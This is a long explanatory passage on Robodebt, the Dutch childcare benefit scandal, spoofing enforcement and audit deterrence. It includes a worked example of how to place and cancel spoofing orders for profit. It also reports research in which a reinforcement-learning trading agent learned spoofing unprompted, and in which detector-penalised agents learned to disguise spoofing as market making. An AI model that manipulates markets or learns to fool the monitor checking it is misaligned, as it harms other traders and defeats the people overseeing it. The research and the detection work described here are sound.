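A high reversal rate in content moderation appeals reveals little about the decisions nobody contested. Carney's ruling revealed much more about uncontested debts, because it rejected a method that the department was using on hundreds of thousands of people. If its reasoning was right, every debt based on averaging alone was invalid, whether or not the person had complained. A lawyer willing to draw that conclusion could have done so from the ruling, without statistics.

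Human Services argued that it could keep averaging because tribunal members disagreed. That disagreement was a good reason to appeal and get an authoritative answer, but the department didn't appeal, which left the question open. Because the tribunal didn't publish rulings at this level, the next person to challenge a debt had to make the same argument from scratch, often before a member who had never heard of the earlier cases.

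The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, opened an inquiry in early 2017. Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice. It then supplied the advice with a new opinion that reached the opposite conclusion, and falsely claimed that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to meet the original concerns. The ombudsman's report in April relied heavily on an assurance of legality from the head of Social Services, who hadn't checked it. Both departments then cited the report to defend a scheme that the inquiry could have ended.

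Two women took the question to the Federal Court in 2019. Madeleine Masterton sued in February, and the department recalculated her debt five days later. Deanna Amato sued in June. The government tried to avoid a ruling on averaging in both cases. In October, its lawyers advised that it had no arguable defence against Amato. On November 19, it announced that it would stop raising debts solely by averaging, and eight days later it conceded in court that Amato's debt was invalid.

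The exposure window lasted more than four years, including 32 months after Carney's ruling. Unlike Knight Capital's engineers, the Australian officials had correctly diagnosed the problem, but those with the authority to stop the scheme either didn't receive the diagnosis or didn't want it.

### Refunds, two settlements and few penalties

The debts themselves were easy to reverse because the government had the records and the money. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government had asserted Robodebt debts against 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. It refunded that money and dropped claims for about another A$1.76 billion, according to ZDNet's *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure*.

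Compensation took much longer. In 2020 the government settled a class action for A$112 million including legal costs, less than A$300 for each person who had paid. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that the claimants' lawyers had not seen, and in 2024 they sought to reopen the case. The government agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. The court approved the deal on June 23, 2026, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), which describes the scheme as a "fiasco in public administration".

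Even this remedy depended on people coming forward, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned that anyone who failed to register would get nothing. According to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 claimants registered. That is fewer than a third of the number who had received a debt. The lawyers also planned to ask that A$71.25 million of the compensation go to the company that had funded the case, which would leave an average of about A$3,200 for each registered claimant.

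The scheme cost more than it saved. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion. By 2022, before the second settlement, the scheme had saved an estimated A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and wind back.

Few officials have faced consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which announced in June 2024 that it would not investigate because doing so would add nothing in the public interest (Robertson, 2025, *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission*). It reversed that decision and began an investigation in April 2025.

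The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of the six engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The Commission found that Mark Withnell of Human Services intentionally misled Social Services officials while the proposal was on its way to Cabinet, and that Serena Wilson of Social Services intentionally misled the ombudsman. It cleared the other four. It referred nobody to prosecutors because key admissions from its investigation could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

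### Three separate faults in the Dutch system

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks afterwards whether parents were entitled to it. The scandal combined a severe way of reclaiming money, a risk-scoring model and the improper use of nationality, though people often describe it as the work of a biased algorithm.

Reclaiming benefits did the most financial damage. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves, and if they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the authority could take back the whole year's benefit. For example, if a mother received €12,000 in benefit and owed the childminder €1,500 herself, but could prove she had paid only €1,300, a proportional rule would reclaim about €180. Under the all-or-nothing practice, she would have to repay €12,000, or €36,000 if she made the same mistake in three years.

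From 2013 the risk model helped the authority decide whom to check by scoring applications, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that these officials received no explanation of a high score. Their involvement probably kept the decisions outside GDPR Article 22, the rule on solely automated decisions, but without an explanation they could hardly judge whether the suspicion was fair.

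One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In July 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the tax authority had wrongly kept data on the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, and that staff had used nationality when searching for organised fraud. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021.

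These faults made each other worse, but correcting one would not have corrected the others. The all-or-nothing practice would still have ruined families if the authority had chosen them by lottery, and singling out foreigners would still have been discrimination if it had reclaimed only €180. The model also did not select all the victims. In 2014, a fraud team suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of around 300 families who used it, without first establishing that the individual parents had done anything wrong.

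### Courts that agreed with the tax authority

Dutch parents won few cases that others could rely on. They first had to object to the tax authority, which reviewed its own decision. If that failed, they could go to court, but the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, held that the law required the authority to reclaim the full amount. The court abandoned that reading only in October 2019, and two years later acknowledged that it had kept to it for too long.

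Other checks identified the problem, but the tax authority was slow to act on them. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, advised that the Eindhoven parents deserved compensation. The national ombudsman reached a similar conclusion that August after examining the treatment of 232 families. The authority set aside Palmen's memo and didn't follow the ombudsman's recommendation to compensate the parents until much later. The memo became public only in 2020. Palmen became the minister responsible for redress in December 2024.

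A parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, blaming ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned on January 15, 2021, but Mark Rutte won the election that March and remained prime minister. In February 2024, a longer parliamentary inquiry concluded in *Blind to People and the Law* that a similar scandal could happen again.

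The Dutch government set aside €500 million for redress in March 2020. Within about two years, its cost estimate had passed €5 billion, and it has risen since. The government offered recognised victims at least €30,000, which attracted many applicants, and officials had to examine each case individually. By early 2025, about 69,000 parents had applied, and the government had recognised roughly 40,000 as victims.

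### Where review broke down

Both countries had records, appeals and an ombudsman, but review failed at different steps. Australia's tribunal identified the fault, but nobody stopped the scheme. In the Netherlands, the top court misjudged the fault, so a parent who appealed all the way could still lose. The ombudsmen helped little, because Australia's accepted false assurances and the Dutch one could only make recommendations.

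In both countries, the agency that made a decision was also the first to review it. This works well for correcting clerical errors, but it is a poor test of a policy on which the agency's budget or reputation depends. In Australia, some of the officials who had promised savings from income averaging would also have had to admit that it was unlawful.

The people affected also found it hard to challenge the decisions. Australians needed old payslips, and many had stopped receiving benefits and moved by the time the letters came. Dutch parents often didn't know which document the authority thought was missing. If the authority decided that parents had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, it also refused them an affordable repayment plan, and a parent repaying €36,000 was unlikely to hire a lawyer.

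The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies identify tribunal rulings with wide legal significance and report them to senior officials, and that the tribunal publish them. It also recommended that staff pause debt recovery during a dispute, unless the law expressly allows recovery to continue, and that the government consider creating a body to audit automated decisions. In its response, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle.

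Publishing the tribunal's rulings would probably help most, because claimants could then use earlier rulings in their favour without relying on the agency. Better circulation within the agency is a weaker safeguard, since Human Services staff had already compiled summaries of the rulings in 2017 and the department's chief lawyer had received them. A stricter rule would give an agency a fixed period, say 60 days, either to appeal a ruling against its method or to stop using the method on anyone. Under that rule, Robodebt would have ended or reached a higher court in May 2017.

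### What repayment could not restore

Refunding a payment does not undo the harm it caused, such as missed rent. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts. It knew of a third death that appeared to result from the scheme, and was confident that there had been others. Staff who took the calls also suffered, and one told the inquiry they had been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder.

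The second Australian settlement offers compensation for some of this harm. Under the proposed terms, people who had repaid an invalid debt could take a fixed payment of between A$750 and A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment. The assessment allows up to A$50,000 for an injury or psychiatric illness and can compensate bereaved relatives who became ill. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the expected start of the individual payments, more than 11 years after some people received their letters in late 2016.

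Dutch parents lost homes, jobs and marriages under the pressure of their debts. The authorities also placed 1,675 children from affected families outside the home between 2015 and 2021, according to Statistics Netherlands. When the agency later compared affected families with similar ones, it found little evidence that the scandal had made such placements more likely. Many of the families were already in difficulty, which may be partly why a sudden debt did them so much harm. The comparison used averages, so it can't rule out that debt led to placements in some families. In those cases, compensation can pay for a lawyer or a larger flat, but a child who has spent six years with foster parents may no longer want to move back.

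### What automation added

Both scandals were partly failures of law and politics that didn't depend on computers. A clerk could have averaged an annual income of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights by hand. Australian officials misled Cabinet and the ombudsman, and Dutch judges upheld the all-or-nothing practice. In early 2017 the Australian department added a manual step before it averaged anyone's income, but this didn't make Robodebt lawful because the staff who carried it out applied the same invalid method. Over the scheme's last three financial years, between 52% and 66% of the debts still involved averaging.

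The objection correctly explains why the debts were wrong, but not why there were so many. Human Services had stored about 860,000 mismatches between its own records and the tax office's, and wanted to "clean up" all of them. Officials who had to phone an employer about each one could never have finished the list, so they would have had to focus on the cases that looked most serious. Automation let the department accuse someone with almost no effort, but disproving the accusation was as slow as before and was now the recipient's job. The department still ended up with some of that work, and had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to answer the calls.

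Automation also removed people who might have noticed the fault. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on the early, more manual version, saw that the process didn't collect the information needed to calculate a debt properly. She told her superiors in 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017. She could give these warnings because she was looking at individual files, but nobody acted on them. The Royal Commission called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did".

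Automation mattered less in the Dutch scandal than in Robodebt, because the model selected only some of the victims, and people and courts decided what happened to them. Automation did make the selection harder to challenge, since neither the parent nor the official could see what had raised the risk score.

The same uniformity that spread the Australian error also made it easier to reverse. Once the government accepted that averaging alone could not establish a debt, it could search its records for the people affected, as it could have done in 2017, and refund them without waiting for each to appeal.

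## Finding and prosecuting spoofing in electronic markets

Australia could refund payments on its invalid debts because it knew whom it had billed and how much they had paid. Exchanges keep even more detailed records, timed to a fraction of a second, but they rarely refund traders who were tricked by someone else's false orders. Investigators can see from these records what a trader did, but to prove spoofing they must also show what the trader intended, often years later.

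### A trick that takes less than a second

For each share, an exchange keeps an order book, a list of the orders waiting to trade. Buyers' orders are called bids and sellers' orders are called offers. Suppose one share's book looks like this:

| Bid price | Shares wanted | Offer price | Shares for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | 900 | $20.01 | 800 |
| $19.99 | 1,100 | $20.02 | 1,000 |
| $19.98 | 1,200 | $20.03 | 1,300 |

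A trader who wants to sell 500 shares can get $20.00 a share immediately. To get one tick (the smallest price step) more, $20.01, she has to queue behind the 800 shares already on offer at that price and hope that buyers turn up.

A trader who wants to sell shares can cheat by placing bids she plans to cancel. She places her genuine offer of 500 shares at $20.01, then bids for 5,000 shares at $19.99 and another 5,000 at $19.98. Bids now make up 79% of the shares in this part of the order book, up from 47%. Many trading programs treat such an imbalance as a sign that the price is about to rise, so they buy everything on offer at $20.01, including her 500 shares. The lowest offer is now $20.02. She cancels both large bids, perhaps half a second after she placed them.

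She has gained one cent on each of 500 shares, or $5. If she then uses false offers to buy the shares back at $20.00, that $5 is her profit on the round trip, before fees. A program that did this 1,000 times a day would make $5,000 a day, or $1.25 million over 250 trading days. Her main risk is that a large seller arrives and she has to buy 10,000 shares she doesn't want. She reduces that risk by bidding just below the best price and cancelling quickly.

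This is spoofing, and because she stacked her false bids at several prices, it is also layering. In 2010 the US Congress banned spoofing by name in markets for futures, which are agreements to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. According to King & Spalding's *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement*, the trader must intend to cancel the order when she places it, so a trader who places a genuine order and then changes her mind hasn't broken this law. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, says in a passage quoted in Justia's *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Oystacher et al* that an order can be a spoof even if part of it trades.

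### Rebuilding the trick from the records

Traders can't easily prove that someone has spoofed them, because public market data doesn't show who placed each order. As Byrd (2022) notes in *Learning Not to Spoof*, outsiders can't tell whether large bids and a small offer came from the same person. The exchange can see which account placed each order. Its surveillance staff sort an account's orders, changes, trades and cancellations by time and replay the order book as it stood at each moment. If the trader used several accounts or brokers, staff must also establish that the accounts are linked.

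Software searches these records for suspicious patterns, such as a large order opposite a small one, or a large order that disappears just after the small one trades. False orders spread over several prices within milliseconds leave a distinct trace in the order book, according to *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025). But *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2024) warns that a trader can hide the steps of a spoof among the many other updates to a busy book.

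If a trader makes a sale and then immediately cancels a much larger bid, that proves little on its own, but a repeated pattern is harder to explain as coincidence. Suppose honest traders happen to do this after one sale in 50. In 1,000 sales, an honest trader would do it about 20 times, and rarely more than 30. A trader who does it 600 times is almost certainly following a rule.

An investigator then has to find out the purpose of the trading program's rule. A market maker, a firm that continually offers both to buy and to sell, moves its orders whenever prices change. It may have a legitimate reason to do so after its own sale, which may be a sign that the price is rising. Investigators therefore read the trader's messages, examine the program's code and question whoever wrote it. *An Explainable Market Integrity Monitoring System with Multi-Source Attention Signals* (2026) points out that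 machine-learning models give little insight into why they flagged a trade. An alert from such a model can therefore be a poor starting point, since a court will want to hear about the orders rather than a score.

Exchanges often do the early work. Foley & Lardner's *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another Event Contracts Case* (2026) describes a 2026 case about event contracts, which pay out depending on whether something happens. The exchange found the suspicious trades, investigated them and referred the matter to the CFTC.

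### The Consolidated Audit Trail

A single exchange can't see the false orders a trader places on another exchange. US regulators could request trading records from brokers, but their standard system for doing so covers only completed trades. That system can't expose spoofing on its own because it leaves out the false orders, which never trade.

The SEC proposed a Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) in May 2010, less than three weeks after the flash crash. The exchanges and FINRA finished building it only in 2024. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that brokers and exchanges report each step in an order's life, from its creation through any routing and changes to its execution or cancellation. The system links these reports into one history, and a customer code lets investigators follow the same person across brokers and markets. The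 trail covers US shares and options, but not futures, where traders committed most of the best-known spoofing.

The cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail has been in dispute for years. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges' first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. The volume of data explains much of the increase. The original plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system received 154 trillion in 2024. If the two counts are comparable, the cost per million records fell from about $3.80 to $1.60.

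In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the plan for dividing that bill, after the trading firm Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association, a trade group, sued. The court put its decision on hold to give the SEC time for an economic analysis, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). The SEC cut costs that September and again in March 2026, when it shortened the time the system must keep data and reduced some processing, as XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) reports. The 2026 budget is about $156 million. Opponents challenged the revised funding plan in court that March.

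The other dispute is about privacy. The American Securities Association's president called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (quoted in Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). In January 2026 the SEC ended the collection of names, addresses and years of birth. This was a reasonable concession, because investigators can still find the pattern through the customer code and then ask the broker for the name. Asking the broker takes some time, but the delay matters little in a case that lasts years.

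On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed taking over the system and paying for it with money from Congress. FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq and several others had supported public funding, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The public can comment on the proposal until January 25, 2027. Public funding would remove the fees that led to the lawsuits, but it would also let Congress weaken market surveillance by cutting its budget.

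The proposal would require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. Two firms' clocks could therefore be 100 milliseconds apart, enough to reverse the apparent order of a sale and a cancellation that passed through different brokers. This matters less on a single exchange, which records the sequence in which it handled the orders.

### Three cases and how long they took

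Michael Coscia, a futures trader from New Jersey, made about $1.4 million between August and October 2011 using two trading programs. JD Supra's *Prosecutors Record First-Ever Conviction for ‘Spoofing’* describes how "Flash Trader" placed a small order on one side of the market while "Quote Trader" placed large ones on the other and cancelled them just before they could trade. In July 2013 he settled with US and UK regulators, paying $3.1 million in fines, giving up his profits and accepting a one-year trading suspension, according to Mondaq's *High Frequency Trader Sentenced in First Criminal Spoofing Case*. Prosecutors charged him the following year, and in 2015 he became the first person convicted under the US spoofing ban.

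The National Law Review explains that the case against Coscia depended on how he had designed his software. His programmer testified that Coscia had wanted a program that acted "like a decoy". On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of his small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. A trader who wanted the large orders to trade would have fixed a program that filled so few of them.

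Navinder Sarao traded futures on the S&P 500 share index from his parents' house in west London. From 2009 to 2014 he used a program that kept several large sell orders a few ticks above the market and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they rarely traded. He admitted making at least $12.8 million from the scheme. US prosecutors said his orders had also contributed to the flash crash of May 2010. An opinion article in The Hill calls the claim that he caused it "risible", and an official inquiry in 2010 had concentrated on a large sale by an investment fund. Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016. In January 2020, after he had spent four months in a British prison and helped prosecutors with other cases, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

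JPMorgan traders placed hundreds of thousands of false orders in precious-metals and US Treasury markets between 2008 and 2016. In September 2020, the bank paid $920 million in a settlement that let it avoid a criminal conviction if it kept to the terms. Courts later sent several of its former traders to prison. The civil case against one of them, Gregg Smith, ended only around January 2026, when a court imposed penalties and trading bans on precious-metals spoofers, according to BrokersView's *CFTC Announces Enforcement Updates*.

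| Case | Conduct | First sanction | Criminal outcome | Years from first act to first sanction | Years from first act to criminal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia | Aug–Oct 2011 | Civil settlements, July 2013 | Three years' prison, July 2016 | 2 | 5 |
| Sarao | 2009–2014 | Guilty plea, Nov 2016 | Home detention, Jan 2020 | 7 | 11 |
| JPMorgan (the bank) | 2008–2016 | Settlement, Sept 2020 | Deferred prosecution, Sept 2020 | 12 | 12 |

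Slow detection explains only part of these delays. The Chicago exchange had questioned Sarao about his orders by May 2010. According to the CFTC, JPMorgan received alerts from its own surveillance system, questions from the exchange and a complaint from one of its traders, but failed to stop the spoofing. In both cases, the market remained exposed to spoofing for years after someone had noticed it.

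### Why the trades stand

Exchanges almost never cancel trades caused by spoofing, even though the buyers who paid $20.01 in the example could argue that their trades were based on a lie. The rules that left Knight Capital with most of its losses allow cancellation only when a price is far from normal, and a spoofer moves the price by a tick or two. By the time investigators have proved the fraud, the buyers have long since resold the shares to people who had nothing to do with it.

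Compensating victims requires identifying them and calculating their losses. The buyers of the 1,300 shares in the example overpaid by at most $13 between them, and some would have paid $20.01 anyway. Few people would file a claim for their part of that. Byrd's market simulation suggests that the losses fall mainly on fast traders who react to the order book. Slower traders did slightly better with a spoofer present, presumably because the fast ones had been making money at their expense.

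Compensation for victims varies widely between cases. About $312 million of JPMorgan's $920 million was for victims, and the rest was penalties and surrendered profits. According to Patomak's *Spoofing Enforcement Cases and Steps to Protect Your Firm*, the Justice Department declined to prosecute a firm that had reported itself for false orders in Treasuries placed between 2014 and 2020, but required it to pay victims $3.6 million and give up $1.96 million. When a case ends only in fines, the money usually goes to the government or the exchange.

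### Whether prosecutions reduced spoofing

About a decade after the 2010 ban, Milbank's *Spoofing under US and UK law* counted 61 CFTC actions and criminal cases against 20 people, 16 of whom prosecutors had charged in 2018 or later. Because these figures measure enforcement, they would rise if spoofing increased or if prosecutors assigned more staff to it.

Researchers have made more progress in describing past spoofing than in measuring how much remains. *Market manipulation in a high-frequency context* (Verhulst, 2024), for example, used visualization methods from particle physics to study the JPMorgan case. The prosecutions didn't deter everyone, since JPMorgan's traders continued for about nine months after Coscia's conviction and the Treasuries scheme lasted until 2020. But these cases can't show how many other traders stopped or switched to subtler methods. Some may also have moved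 to less regulated markets. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) considers it reasonable to assume that spoofing is much more common on crypto exchanges than in regulated share markets.

There is better evidence that changing a market's design can reduce spoofing. The Korea Exchange used to publish the total number of shares in all buy and sell orders, including orders priced too far from the market to trade. With such orders, spoofers could inflate the total at almost no risk. Lee, Eom and Park (2013) used data identifying individual accounts and found that spoofing fell drastically after the exchange changed what it published. The change removed one low-risk way to spoof, but it wouldn't stop the trader in the example, whose bids were close to the market price.

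US enforcement has become less consistent. In 2025 the CFTC merged nine enforcement task forces into two under what it called a "back-to-basics" approach (Paul, Weiss' *CFTC Enforcement* (2026)). By February 2026 it had one commissioner instead of the usual five. In December 2025 it permanently dropped a spoofing case against the energy trading firm Logista and its chief executive over trades in early 2020 (A&O Shearman's *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm* (2025)). In May 2026 Sidney Lebental, a Treasury futures trader, settled with the CFTC for $200,000 and a one-month trading ban without admitting or denying the allegations (Bloomberg Law's *New York Trader to Pay CFTC $200,000 Over Alleged Spoofing* (2026)).

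Prosecutors still bring criminal cases over spoofing. In June 2026 the fund manager Mingran Wang pleaded guilty to a scheme involving more than 3,000 instances of spoofing and agreed to forfeit over $1.3 million, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Parallel DOJ and SEC Spoofing Actions* (2026). The SEC accused him of manipulating more than 150 thinly traded securities. A false order can move the price of such a security further than it could in a busy market.

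In July 2025, a British tribunal upheld the Financial Conduct Authority's fines and bans for three traders who had spoofed Italian government bond futures in 2016. In the EU, national regulators enforce a shared market abuse law, but none of them can see all orders across the bloc. A 2024 EU law requires regulators of the main cross-border markets to set up a system for exchanging order data.

### When honest traders also cancel most of their orders

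A high cancellation rate is weak evidence of spoofing. Traders in US shares cancel well over 90% of their orders. Market makers cancel orders to avoid trading at outdated prices, and if they couldn't, they would quote worse prices to everyone. Vega Economics' *Spoofing Enforcement in an Increasingly Complex World* points out that many firms legally use algorithms that send large numbers of orders.

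The opinion article in The Hill argues that aggressive enforcement may punish legitimate trading and discourage firms from offering to trade, while doing little to reduce price distortions. That risk is real when prosecutors rely on cancellation figures alone. It is much smaller when, as in Coscia's case, they also have the code, the programmer's testimony and a 445-fold gap between the fill rates of small and large orders. Coscia compared his orders to ordinary conditional ones, such as an order to sell if the price falls below a set level. The appeals court replied that traders intend those orders to be filled if the condition is met, whereas Coscia had designed his large orders to avoid being filled.

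Prosecutors would have much less evidence if nobody had designed the pattern. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), an early study, modeled what encourages traders to spoof. It used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximize a reward. Byrd later tested whether a program designed only to make money would learn to spoof by itself.

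He built a simulated market with 1,010 trading programs, ten of which predicted short-term price moves from the order book. He first added a program written to spoof, and spoofing was profitable over 1,160 simulated trading days. He then replaced that program with a learning agent, whose reward was its trading profit minus a small penalty for each request to the exchange. The agent could buy, sell, bid slightly below the market, cancel or replace its bids, or do nothing. Nothing in its instructions or reward referred to spoofing, but it learned that the most profitable strategy was to buy shares, place bids to attract other buyers, and then sell.

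The result shows that unintended spoofing is possible, but not how often it would happen in a real market. Byrd's agent had only a few possible actions, and one of them was bidding below the market while holding shares, so it needed few steps to discover spoofing. The ten programs it exploited also followed a fixed strategy, while real firms would probably notice their losses and adapt.

The US ban is hard to apply to such an agent. The CFTC has said that reckless trading is not spoofing, and Byrd suggests that a firm whose software learned to spoof by accident may not have broken the rule. That defence should weaken once surveillance staff have shown the firm what its software is doing. If the firm keeps the program running, prosecutors can ask what its managers knew and intended from that day on. EU and UK law suits the problem better because regulators can treat orders as manipulation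 if they are likely to give a misleading signal about supply or demand, without having to prove intent. EU law also requires firms to have controls that prevent their trading algorithms from being used for market abuse. These rules give firms a reason to check what their software has learned before a regulator does.

Byrd also tried to prevent the behaviour during training. He trained a detector on about 2.6 million sequences of 20 trading actions, 3.2% of them from spoofers. It gave each new sequence a score *q* between 0 and 1 for how much it resembled spoofing, and he reduced the agent's reward for a profitable trade to

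adjusted reward = profit × (1 − *q*).

A $5 profit with a score of 0.9 would therefore earn the agent only 50 cents. In a second method, he used the score to make suspicious actions less likely when the agent chose its next move. With the detector, the agent avoided spoofing and still made money, though less than it could have by spoofing.

The detector had learned from examples of one kind of spoofing, so an agent might still find another kind that the detector would miss. An agent rewarded for low scores may also learn to disguise its spoofing. Byrd cites an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a spoofing program against a detector, and the program learned to make its orders look like a market maker's. A firm that trains an agent with such a detector therefore needs a different test afterwards, such as comparing how often the agent's large and small orders trade.

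## When the prospect of later punishment changes behaviour

Checking what a trading agent has learned costs a firm money, and fear of a penalty can be one reason to do it. Fines for spoofing come years after the trades and seldom repay the people who lost money, but they may persuade other firms to test their software. Later review can therefore give some control without undoing any decision, if the people who run automated systems expect to be penalized for what those systems do.

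### How large a penalty has to be

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated breaking the law as a choice like any other. People do it if they expect to be better off than they would be by spending their time and money on something else. Let *p* be the chance of punishment, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain. For someone who cares only about the average result, the threat works when

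*p* × *F* > *G*.

If an offence brings in $1,000 and the chance of punishment is 2%, the penalty must exceed $50,000 to deter it. The penalty must be this large because 49 of every 50 offenders pay nothing, though it looks harsh to a judge who sees one $1,000 offence. If the authorities also take back the $1,000, the fine must exceed $49,000. Michael Coscia gave up his $1.4 million profit from spoofing and paid $3.1 million in fines. By the same reasoning, the prospect of those penalties would have deterred him only if he had put his chance of being caught above 31%.

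The chance of punishment is much lower than the chance of an audit, because someone must also find proof and impose a penalty. If auditors audit half of all cases, find proof in a fifth of the bad ones they audit, and courts punish a fifth of those, the chance of punishment, *p*, is 2%.

Catching offenders takes police, auditors and judges, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. Becker showed that if deterrence depends only on the chance of being caught (*p*) multiplied by the fine (*F*), the cheapest policy is to catch very few people and punish them very severely. He thought this might explain the severe sentences in 18th- and 19th-century England and America, where the authorities caught few criminals. Taken literally, the theory implies that a government could deter a $1,000 offence by catching one offender in a million and fining that person $1 billion. Hardly anyone could pay such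 a fine, and it would ruin anyone wrongly convicted.

People with experience of the courts have long believed that a higher chance of punishment deters more than a heavier sentence. Becker's explanation was that offenders tend to like risk. A simpler explanation is that many offenders don't know what the sentence would be, or don't expect it to apply to them.

Delay makes a penalty a weaker deterrent. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a $50,000 fine due in five years is worth about $39,000 today, so it would have to be about $64,000 to have the same effect as an immediate $50,000 fine. The firm may also have closed by then. If one firm in ten closes each year, the fine has to rise to about $108,000. A manager who expects to change jobs within two years may hardly consider a fine that the firm would pay in five.

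*Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) describes research on Puerto Rico, where the government audits municipalities on a fixed schedule. The research found that audits shortly before an election, which voters could act on at once, reduced corruption by about 67% compared with audits shortly after one. The effect was short-lived, and the next round of audits found no difference between the two groups of municipalities.

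### Telling people that an audit is coming

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the threat of an audit in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with government money. In 283 villages chosen at random, officials learned before construction began that government auditors would certainly check the project. The other villages faced the usual audit chance of about 4%.

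To measure theft, Olken sent separate teams of engineers to the finished roads. They dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used, asked suppliers about prices, and asked workers about wages. They also built four short test roads to find out how much material is normally lost without theft. In villages that expected no special audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on the roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected one. Olken puts the reduction at about eight percentage points, though one version of the calculation gives a reduction of less than five points, which could be due to chance.

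The threat of audits, rather than the audits themselves, seems to have reduced the losses. Villages audited both during and after construction lost about as much money as villages where the auditors came only after the engineers had finished measuring.

Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when villages were certain to be audited, because an audit didn't guarantee punishment. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as badly kept ledgers or missing receipts. A missing receipt is suspicious but doesn't prove theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. Officials had more to fear from the public meeting where the auditors read out their findings. In audited villages where the head faced re-election within two years, the estimated share of missing money fell to about 6%.

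Some of the corruption also changed form. Project officials' relatives got more of the jobs in audited villages, perhaps because the auditors checked the accounts and the road but not who was working on it. Audits may also discourage other people from watching. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reanalysed Olken's data and found that encouraging villagers to scrutinise the project reduced losses only in villages where no audit was due.

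### Where more audits made no difference

Zamboni and Litschig worked with Brazil's federal audit agency on a test that covered several kinds of wrongdoing. In May 2009 the agency announced that it would audit 30 of 120 randomly chosen municipalities a year later. This raised the annual risk of an audit for the 120 from about 5% to 25%. When the auditors came, the share of purchases with evidence of corruption was about 15 percentage points lower than in other municipalities. Officials may have moved some corruption to later years or to money that the federal auditors didn't check, but the study couldn't measure this.

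The same announcement did not improve health care, where patients still reported closed clinics and absent doctors. Officials who rig a purchase leave documents behind and risk fines and prison. Health workers risk at most their jobs and can dispute what a patient says about opening hours, so even a fivefold increase in audits has little effect if the audits can't prove misconduct.

The higher risk of an audit also made no difference to cash benefits for poor families, since nearly all the families already met the rules. Zamboni and Litschig suggest this is because local administrators and neighbours can easily see how many children a family has and roughly how much it earns, so cheating is risky even without an audit.

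Danish taxpayers behave similarly. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 people. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and left the other half unaudited. The next year it sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters warning of a 50% or 100% chance of an audit. The audits found almost no cheating on income that employers and banks had reported to the authority, but a good deal on income that only the taxpayer had reported. Past audits and warning letters led people to declare more of this self-reported income but had no effect on the rest.

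In automated trading, an exchange's record of a trader's orders serves the same purpose as the employer's report. The trader can't alter that record, so inspecting the trader's own files adds little. Inspections matter most when the operator holds the only record of what its software did.

### What a past audit changes

Brazil's audit agency has also chosen municipalities to audit by public lottery since 2003. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, each by a team of 10 to 15 auditors who stayed for a week or two. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compares municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. Those with an earlier audit had about 8% less corruption and were 20% more likely to have faced legal action, such as a police raid or a mayor's conviction.

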